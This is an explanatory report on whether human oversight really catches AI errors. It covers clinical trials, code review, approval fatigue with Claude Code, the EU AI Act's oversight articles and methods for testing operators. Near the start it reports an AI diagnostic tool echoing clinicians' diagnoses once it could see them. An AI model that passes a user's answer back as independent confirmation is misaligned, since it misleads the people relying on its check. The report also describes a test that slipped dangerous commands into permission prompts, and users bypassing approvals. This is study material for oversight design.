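A doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently and then compare its view with theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's own in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it went second and could see the clinician's answer. A clinician who took that agreement as confirmation would partly be relying on their own answer repeated back to them.

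### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Everett and colleagues tested whether clinicians do better if they form an opinion before seeing an AI's answer. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged first and then saw the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the two AI groups could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Among those who judged first, seeing the AI's answer raised scores on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

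In the Columbia study, by contrast, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement became more likely to defer to it, especially if it came with an explanation.

Both findings can be true. The AI in Everett's trial scored close to 90% on its own, so clinicians who deferred to it usually gained. Deference does harm when the AI is wrong, which is when a safety argument credits the person with catching the error. Having people judge before they see the AI's answer therefore looks worthwhile if their job is to catch errors, even if it slightly lowers average accuracy. It does not guarantee that they will catch them. Every physician in the dermatology study wrote down an answer before seeing the assistant's, yet in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer.

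### More output than people can review

Participants in these experiments had time set aside to judge each case, but reviewers at work may face a growing queue. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague can review before it is merged.

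By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of human reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

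Applying those shares to each developer's output gives a rough picture of what happened:

| Pull requests per developer per month | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| With no human review | 2.3 | 14.2 |

People went on doing about as much careful reviewing as before while the work grew around them. Reviewers' approvals without comment roughly doubled.

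Meanwhile, the share of pull requests the company accepted stayed fairly level, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, because developers would have had to undo more of the extra code if it had been full of obvious faults.

Flat rates of accepted and undone changes are weak evidence that anyone was checking well. A company can keep its acceptance rate level by making approval easier. The rate of undone changes includes only faults that somebody found after the code went in and dealt with by removing the change, instead of patching it, before the study ended, so it misses security holes that nobody has found yet. The flat rates would also fit a company whose human reviewers had never caught many faults, or one where automated review had successfully taken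 over the job. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many faults were in the code that reviewers approved.

Reviewers don't seem to scrutinize code less because AI wrote it. At one company, AI-written pull requests were as likely as other comparable ones to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

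Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their data from public GitHub projects got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations and found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points between human review rates for AI-written and other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

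### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, often ask permission before they act. People then click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

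That approval rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous, and users reject 300. Those 300 could include all 50 dangerous requests or none of them. A reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%, more than the real users do. Similarly, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read them, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

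Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was to refuse. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was comparing people with auto mode, its software for blocking dangerous commands. Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 and missed 116, of which the testers caught 6. Adding a person as a second layer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is almost no extra protection.

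The company had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, and approval fatigue would produce the same pattern. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

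Many users avoid the interruptions by bypassing permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that does this, so the user had nothing to approve or refuse.

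## Human oversight as a risk control in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, even though people in experiments often miss AI errors. These systems include software for selecting job applicants, assessing credit and helping the police, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

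The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 9 covers the provider's risk management, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 covers the deployer's duties. These requirements start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. A provider can then name a person as the control for some of its system's errors, but the three articles do not make clear how much evidence the provider needs that this person will catch them.

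### What the overseer must be able to do

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, European Commission online copy, as amended to 27 July 2026). Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during normal use and foreseeable misuse, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

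The overseer deals mainly with the errors that remain after the provider has improved the data, tested the system and fixed the problems it found. These errors are likely to be subtler than the ones already fixed.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It has to enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

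| Ability | Step in the response sequence | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice | How visible an anomaly has to be |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recognise | Whether awareness has to change what the overseer does |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise | How often the overseer may get it wrong |
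| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Decide | How the overseer should choose |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Act | How quickly the overseer has to do it |

The list covers the whole response sequence but not how much time the overseer has to complete it. This omission may not matter for recruitment software, because applications can wait while someone investigates, but it matters a great deal if the system controls a physical process and the overseer has ten seconds to find the stop button.

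According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it does so. A European Parliament opinion had cited experiments on over-reliance and warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The final recitals, which explain the law's purposes, omit this warning.

The duty is also fairly weak, because the provider only has to enable people to remain aware of the bias. In the test-track experiment, some drivers who knew their car's limitations still crashed.

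### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

In an illustrative case, each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. If their judgements are independent, the two together confirm

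0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of false matches

0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of true matches

The second checker reduces wrongful identifications by more than two-thirds but also loses nine more true matches in every hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and always agrees with it, the pair still confirm 30% of false matches.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes sequential from parallel checks. In a sequential check, one person reviews another's decision. In a parallel check, neither person knows what the other decided, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The word "separately" in Article 14 seems to fit a parallel check better, though the article doesn't require deployers to hide the first decision. Even in a parallel check, a strong resemblance between two faces can mislead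 both checkers.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, including in settings where a false match might lead to an arrest. The European Commission's *Article 26* still bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage, but one person's confirmation might be enough to satisfy that rule.

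### Design before oversight

A provider must fix an error where technically feasible before relying on someone to watch for it. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose recruitment software marks down applicants who took a year off to care for a parent, and the provider could correct this by retraining the model. Leaving the error for a recruiter to catch would breach the order in Article 9.

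The provider must also judge that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. Article 9 sets no limit on that risk, but it requires tests before the system goes on sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. The article doesn't specify whether a threshold should apply to the software alone or to the software and its human reviewer together, so a provider could set one for the accuracy of either.

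Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a serious enough risk even when staff follow the instructions. But the deployer is free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so it decides how many reviewers to employ and how many cases each one handles.

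In 2026, an amending regulation usually called the Omnibus relaxed a separate rule on AI literacy, meaning staff's general knowledge of AI (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not amend Article 26's requirement for competent overseers.

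### Whether oversight has to work

Some of the wording in Article 14 suggests that the provider only has to make oversight possible, such as the references to people who "can" oversee the system and to the provider "enabling" them to do so. There is also a practical argument for this reading, since the provider doesn't employ the overseers and can't make them pay attention.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether measures to raise awareness of automation bias have worked. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have told overseers that automation bias exists.

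Article 9 may provide a stronger argument. A provider has to judge the remaining risk from each hazard. If it relies on the overseer to make that risk acceptable, it needs some idea of how often the overseer will succeed. Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify. VDE, a German engineering association that sells advice on complying with the Act, adds that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. Verification may not show that oversight works, because a provider could verify that a stop button works without verifying that anyone presses it in time.

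Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges. Until the Court rules on the point, it seems most workable to divide the burden of proof. The provider would show that suitable people can catch the errors under stated conditions, and the deployer would show that it maintains those conditions.

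### A recruiter as the control for wrongful rejections

A hypothetical provider sells software for ranking job applicants. One employer receives 10,000 applications a month. The software recommends rejecting 8,000 of them, including 400 from people who should have had an interview. In its risk file, the provider lists wrongful rejection as a hazard and "a recruiter reviews the recommendation" as the control.

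| What the recruiter does | Wrongful rejections left each month |
|---|---|
| Corrects 90% of them | 40 |
| Corrects half of them | 200 |
| Corrects 10% of them | 360 |
| Never opens the list of rejected applicants | 400 |

The entry in the risk file is the same in all four cases. If a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing every rejection takes about 267 hours a month. If an employer gives one recruiter 40 hours a month to do this, the recruiter has 18 seconds for each rejected applicant.

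The evidence that the provider and employer need depends on which reading is right:

| Question | If oversight only has to be possible | If oversight has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recruiter see the rejected applicants? | A screen that lists them | Records of how many the recruiter opens |
| Can the recruiter recognise a wrongful rejection? | Instructions on the software's limits and a notice about automation bias | A trial with known wrongful rejections among the cases, and a target catch rate set beforehand |
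| Is the recruiter competent? | A training certificate | Trial results for recruiters with that training |
| Is there enough time? | A recommended workload | The same trial at the employer's actual workload |
| Can the recruiter override the software? | A button that works, and a written policy giving the recruiter authority | Records of overrides and of what managers did about them |

Companies don't always produce even the evidence in the middle column. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that deployers tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to show human oversight.

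The trial should also count unnecessary corrections. Of the software's 8,000 rejections, 7,600 are correct. If a wary recruiter reinstates 10% of those applicants, the employer interviews 760 unsuitable people, almost twice the 400 whom the software wrongly rejected.

Such a trial is easiest to set up when the errors are matters of fact. If the software has overlooked a driving licence that the job requires, everyone can agree that the rejection was wrong. Unfairness is harder to test for. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from another study, in which a provider promises that its software will select applicants from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's threshold, although one more interview for a woman would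 have made the rates equal.

The recruiter may see these numbers and still consider the process fair. A court might disagree, since EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. If the provider, the employer and the court can't agree on which rejections are wrongful, nobody can calculate what share of the wrongful ones the recruiter catches.

The best evidence on how people handle discriminatory recommendations comes from a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes. The study included 1,400 professionals in experiments on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests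 ahead of fairness. A recruiter who behaves like this may still catch a missing licence, but the provider shouldn't rely on that recruiter to catch discrimination.

An employer that relies on an inattentive recruiter may also have a problem under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice looked at whether a loan decision rested decisively on an automated score, even though a person at the bank had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make what counts as an automated decision. The recruiter who follows the ranking almost every time could put the employer in that position.

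### A duty on the provider for a bias in the workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize how the Act assigns responsibility for automation bias. Research links the bias to screen design, which the provider controls, and to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which depend on the employer or the individual. Yet Article 14 addresses only the provider, and Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

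In the recruitment example, the employer could make even an excellent warning from the provider useless by allowing 18 seconds per applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes whatever measures against the bias are within the employer's control. This interpretation is sensible, but an employer could object that lawmakers named the bias in only one of the articles.

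Enforcement would be difficult under any reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves that a recruiter relied too heavily on the software. Re-running the process as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review working conditions, including the time recorded for each decision. A record of 8,000 decisions in 40 hours would be fairly persuasive evidence of over-reliance. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so an applicant who complains after a year may find that the logs no longer exist.

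They also object that the Act singles out automation bias, although people sometimes trust software too little, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias could fill the screen with warnings that the software may be unreliable and push recruiters into unnecessary corrections. The employer would pay for the extra interviews, and some applicants could lose places they should have had.

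Their last concern is that Article 14 doesn't apply to a system unless it is high-risk. Article 6 lets a provider assess its own system and exempt it, even in a sensitive field, if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Article 6 doesn't define how good that review must be, so a provider might use an untested review to avoid the duty to design for effective oversight. (A system that profiles individuals, as software for ranking applicants normally does, can't use the exemption.)

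According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

### Oversight as a justification for weak systems

Other critics think oversight requirements can make matters worse. Ben Green argued in 2022 that such policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency that would never let unreliable software decide on its own may buy the same software if an official signs off each decision. Melanie Fink, who has written about Article 14, also sees limits to how effective the required oversight can be.

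The EDPS similarly warns that companies may use human oversight to justify releasing defective software, and may put off thorough testing because they expect people to catch the defects. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

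Even an official who recognises an error may not feel free to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, welfare staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but many worked under targets that rewarded volume and processed the notices without proper review.

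The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such failures are. They also predate the Act's requirements. If the Polish job centres had been subject to Article 26, a manager who prohibited overrides would have denied advisers the authority the article requires. The Act therefore addresses the problem on paper, provided that a regulator checks what happens to the people who use the override button as well as whether the button exists.

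### Other reasons for having a person

Defenders of the Act can answer that it never treats oversight as the only safeguard. The EDPS calls oversight one of several complementary measures. Suppose better design cuts the 400 wrongful rejections to 40. A recruiter who catches only half of those leaves 20. Even a mediocre overseer is therefore useful, as long as the provider doesn't claim that the recruiter catches more than half. An unusual career history could still confuse both the software and the recruiter.

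Oversight also has purposes besides catching errors, such as protecting dignity. A rejected applicant may reasonably want another person to have considered the application, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first and accept some human error as a result.

Another is contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Article 26 supports this by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system in one of the sensitive fields helps make decisions about them. If 2% of the 8,000 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the recruiter needs about 53 hours a month. That is not much more than the 40 hours for glancing at everyone, and each of the 160 reviews can be thorough. But contestability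 only helps applicants who ask, and many won't know that their rejection was a mistake.

Oversight can also give people someone to hold accountable, if the overseer had enough time and authority to decide differently. The EDPS warns that organisations may otherwise blame the overseer for the system's failures, as companies have done with pilots and plant operators.

These are good reasons to require a person even if that person catches few errors, so they aren't evidence that the person has reduced the number of wrongful rejections.

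### Dates, standards and guidelines

The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk requirements. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review. The official text gives these dates:

| System | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed sensitive fields, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
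| Systems covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

(Components of certain large EU databases have until 31 December 2030, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.)

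The rule for older systems could leave a large gap. If a private employer is using recruitment software before 2 December 2027 and its design never changes significantly, Article 14 will not apply to it. The rule also gives providers a reason not to improve the design of old products.

The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own safety laws. This group also includes aircraft and cars, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the autopilots and driver-assistance systems that have supplied much of the evidence about human monitoring. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements where existing product laws give equal or better protection. It must set out the details by 2 August 2027.

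The start was postponed partly because companies lacked detailed instructions. In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission listed missing standards and guidance among the problems that could jeopardise the Act's start.

The standard EN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. According to VDE, it was still under development in February 2026. It should explain how oversight fits into risk management, what providers should build into their systems and what they should tell deployers, including the skills overseers need. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a companion standard, EN 18228, turns Article 9 into a step-by-step risk management process.

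The wording of these standards may determine in practice whether oversight has to work. Once the EU adopts a standard under the Act, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. If EN 18229-1 requires a working override button and a page of instructions, most providers will probably do no more. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be ideal, but doubt that standards bodies will require anything so expensive. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. A checklist would at least make a provider consider workload, though the provider could complete it without learning how many errors its overseers catch.

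The Commission's guidelines have not settled the question either. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. The draft covers which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. Under the Omnibus, the later guidelines must cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so they could explain how the provider's duties fit with the deployer's, but they will not be binding. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety laws, but none for guidelines on oversight.

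## How an assumed response can be tested, limited or replaced

Designers of machines and medical devices had to decide how far to rely on the user long before the EU AI Act. Their standards let them do so only after they have tried other measures.

Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, the designer first removes or reduces the hazard through the design itself, then adds guards and other protective devices, and finally gives the user information such as warnings and instructions. If a press can crush a hand, for example, the designer could make the opening too narrow for a finger. If the work needs a wide opening, the designer could fit a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one. A "keep hands clear" label comes last because it works only if the operator reads and obeys it every time.

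ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and Article 9 of the AI Act use almost the same order and add training to the last step.

An alarm is hard to place in this order. It is equipment, and the EU's medical device rules list alarms among the protective measures of the middle step, but it protects people only if someone responds. Labels have the same main weakness. An engineer who classes a "high-level alarm" as a protective device may be crediting a human response without noticing.

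### Whether a warning counts as risk reduction

In Europe, a dispute arose over whether the last step, giving users safety information, reduces risk at all. ISO 14971 treated this information as a way to control risk, but the EU directive on medical devices described it as informing users about the risks that remained after other measures. An annex to the 2012 European edition of the standard addressed such differences and concluded that manufacturers should not claim any further risk reduction for information they give to users. Taken literally, this meant that a manufacturer that printed "do not use near an MRI scanner" on a pump had to estimate the risk as if the warning had no effect.

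The strict reading stops manufacturers from lowering a risk on paper just by adding a sentence to the manual. But for some hazards, a warning is the only control. If a device has to contain a material that a few patients are allergic to, telling the surgeon does prevent injuries.

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 and its guidance distinguish instructions from disclosure. An instruction such as "Disconnect the battery before cleaning" can count as a risk control because it tells the user how to avoid harm. A disclosure such as "One patient in 100 develops a rash" helps a doctor decide whether to use the device, but it doesn't make the rash less likely. The EU regulation that replaced the directive also counts warnings and training as risk controls, but lists them last. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their controls are effective, so a manufacturer that claims credit for an instruction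 should be able to show that people follow it.

### Testing people who don't know what is coming

In a sound test, the participants are the kind of people who will do the job, and they aren't told which failure to expect. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives aircraft manufacturers voluntary guidance on choosing pilots. For certification tests, it ranks operational pilots, who fly for airlines and other customers, first and development test pilots last. A "naïve" pilot has not seen the test plan or helped to develop the system and, if the test concerns a whole aircraft, has not flown it before. The sample should include pilots near the start of their careers, with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft, as well as pilots with more than 3,000 hours.

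Pilots who aren't trained on the equipment before the test will make mistakes that are poor evidence about its design, but a briefing that dwells on one alert reveals what is about to fail. Any simulator session also makes pilots expect trouble. A company can reduce this effect by including long stretches, or whole sessions, in which nothing goes wrong.

A test of an assumed response should reproduce the whole failure with all its alerts, which Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX did not do. Participants also need their normal workload, such as radio calls for a pilot or a full queue for someone who reviews AI recommendations.

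GAMA warns that facing repeated, demanding failures in these tests can tire operational pilots, reduce their confidence and teach them responses that would be wrong on the aircraft they fly at work.

The company should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed research for the FAA and interviewed staff who evaluate new aircraft. When one crew fails an evaluation, the cause might be the design, poor training or that particular crew. In the past, evaluators used their own judgement on whether to allow another attempt or discount the pilot as an outlier, and did not document the decision. If a safety argument depends on nearly every crew coping, discarding a crew that failed removes the most important result.

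### What five crews can show

GAMA recommends testing three to five crews, including the certification authority's. This table shows how likely five crews are to reveal a problem, if each fails independently:

| Share of all crews who would fail | Chance that at least one of five fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% |

Testing five crews will probably expose a design that confuses half of all pilots, and watching them may reveal why. But five crews are too few to establish a failure rate. If all five succeed, up to 45% of crews might still fail (at 95% confidence). Even showing that 90% of people can cope requires 29 successes without a failure, as in the tests for cars.

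With so few participants, the company should report every response time, together with the deadline and the number of people who never finished. The times that Cardosi and colleagues collected vary greatly with the situation:

| Situation | Response time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Collision alert after 40 seconds of advance warning | Under 2 seconds | Simulator average |
| Alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds | Simulator studies of one aircraft |
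| Automation unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds | Average for the 7 of 16 pilots who responded correctly |
| Bird strike disables both engines | 35 seconds | NTSB assumption for an Airbus A320 crew |

No single figure would suit all four. The 8 to 11 seconds consist of two or three to detect the alert, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to start doing it. The total is at least twice the four seconds that manufacturers used to assume.

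Cardosi and colleagues found few published response times, partly because manufacturers treat their own data as proprietary. They consider simulator results a best case and doubt that the results apply directly to other pilots or tasks. They suggest that the FAA consider collecting pilot performance data, perhaps from anonymised airline records, to help it judge manufacturers' assumptions.

### Timed drills in process plants

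Process plants can test far more people, because the operators already work there and a drill takes 10 to 15 minutes. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, gives the example of a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms for which the site credits a response. Testing every operator on every alarm takes 2,600 drills a year, or about 430 hours at ten minutes each.

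Bridges proposes a random sample of 131 drills instead, which takes each operator about an hour a year. If eight or more responses are wrong or late, the site loses the credit for all 130 alarms. This is a fairly strict test. A site whose operators fail one time in ten, the most the usual credit allows, has about a 4% chance of passing. A site whose operators fail one time in 20 still loses the credit about a third of the time.

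Because a drill is less stressful than a real emergency, Bridges assumes that operators fail twice as often in real events and halves the limit, so four failures are enough to lose the credit. The test is still less strict than it looks, because operators who fail 5% of drills would fail 10% of real events on this assumption, and they have about a 10% chance of passing.

A bigger problem is that pooling the alarms can hide a response that no operator can carry out. Suppose one of the 130 responses needs a valve that somebody has padlocked, so all 20 operators would fail. The chance that the sample misses this alarm is more than one in three, and if the alarm is included, it will probably add only one or two failures. Bridges also describes a more careful plan, with ten groups of 13 similar alarms and 91 drills per group. The padlocked valve would then cause about seven failures in its group,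 which is over the limit of five. But it's simpler to walk through each response once and check for obstacles like this.

A test signal on the ordinary alarm screen would also test whether operators notice the alarm, which card drills don't test, as long as the site can keep the drill from disturbing the process. When the warning comes from an inspection round instead of an alarm, noticing the problem can take most of the response time. Bridges points out that if operators make rounds every four hours, the site has to allow at least four hours for them to discover the problem.

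Frequent drills also improve the performance they measure, so the results apply only while the drills continue. Drills show how operators handle faults the site has foreseen, but reveal much less about how they would handle unforeseen ones.

### Records from real operations

Airlines already record what pilots do when something goes wrong on an ordinary flight. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a project at MITRE, which runs the FAA's research and development centre. The researchers searched five years of data from 30 million flights for stalls and for aircraft that came too close together, and narrowed the data to 16,000 flight records. They measured how long crews took to complete each step of the recovery, compared this with the time available, and calculated how likely crews were to run out of time or make a mistake.

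These pilots were surprised, which no simulator can guarantee. A large number of records can also reveal rare failures. If crews failed at a recovery once in 1,000 attempts, 16,000 attempts would include about 16 failures, while a simulator programme of normal size would probably include none.

Even 30 million flights may not be enough for rarer faults, since a fault that occurs once in 10 million flights would appear only about three times. Manufacturers also have to make their assumptions before a new aircraft has any flight records. Flight recorders log alerts and control movements but not pilots' thoughts, so their data can't distinguish a pilot who noticed a problem late from one who noticed it at once but hesitated.

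MITRE hopes to adapt the nuclear industry's human reliability analysis software and use its results in certification. Cardosi and colleagues argue against using human error probabilities in certification, because people vary with training, fatigue and circumstances in ways that components don't. Their objection is strongest when an engineer applies a failure rate from one cockpit to another. It is weaker when the rate comes from observing how often today's crews fail at one well-defined recovery, because those are the crews being assessed.

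Accident and incident databases mostly record what pilots did wrong. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin proposes a way to record rescues. An observer answers a few yes-or-no questions to get a score, which is higher if the pilot prevented an emergency than if the pilot made a routine correction. The score also shows whether the pilot followed a published procedure or had to improvise.

Joslin tried the scale on voluntary safety reports, starting with 139 that mentioned automation and intervention. In one, the guidance display showed the aircraft on course, but the pilot had to intervene to avoid missing the runway. He left out cases in which pilots corrected their own mistakes or each other's.

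Nobody verifies these reports, and pilots who fail to intervene may not survive to file one, so engineers can't use the scale to measure how often pilots succeed. They can still use it to identify which problems pilots are solving for the automation, and so what a replacement would have to do.

### Rewriting "the operator will respond"

To test the assumption that "the operator will respond to the high-level alarm", a company first has to specify who responds, to what and by when. Bridges prefers a deadline no more than halfway between the alarm and the accident. He also wants the operator to have more than five minutes to respond from the control room, or more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant.

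In the Process Safety Leadership Group's example, a 20-metre fuel tank would overflow seven minutes after the alarm sounds. Half of that time, 3.5 minutes, is too short under Bridges's rule even if the operator only has to click on a screen. If somebody has to walk to the valve and the level rises 4 centimetres a minute, the alarm has to sound when the level is more than 80 centimetres below the top.

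Suppose the company sets it at 88 centimetres. The tank then takes 22 minutes to overflow, so the deadline is 11 minutes. The company can now write a claim that a test could disprove: when the independent high-level alarm on tank 4 sounds, the operators on duty stop the flow within 11 minutes at least nine times in ten, including at night and during plant upsets.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | The company withdraws the credit if |
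|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An operator notices the alarm within 1 minute | Unannounced test signals on every shift, some during busy periods | The control room is ever empty, or alarms become more frequent than in the tests |
| Recognise | The operator works out that tank 4 is overfilling, even if its ordinary gauge looks normal | Simulator trials with a stuck gauge | Operators in the trials dismiss the alarm as false too often |
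| Decide | The operator chooses to stop the flow without asking a supervisor, within 6 minutes of the alarm | Trial results and records of past stoppages, including unnecessary ones | A manager penalises someone for stopping a delivery |
| Act | A colleague closes the valve within another 4 minutes | Timed closures from the furthest point of the site | The valve fails a test, or the night shift loses its second person |

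Bridges allows these five minutes for recognising and deciding in a simple process with a written guide. One minute is left over. The company also needs to test the complete sequence, because a crew can do well at each step separately and still run out of time.

Someone has to watch for the conditions in the last column, and the site needs a plan for when one occurs, such as filling more slowly or posting a person at the tank. Without a plan, the site withdraws the credit on paper but keeps filling the tank as before.

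Monkhouse has developed a reusable pattern for a safety argument for cars that share control with the driver, and has tried it on several driving features. She regards the work as a proof of concept that engineers who develop cars still need to test.

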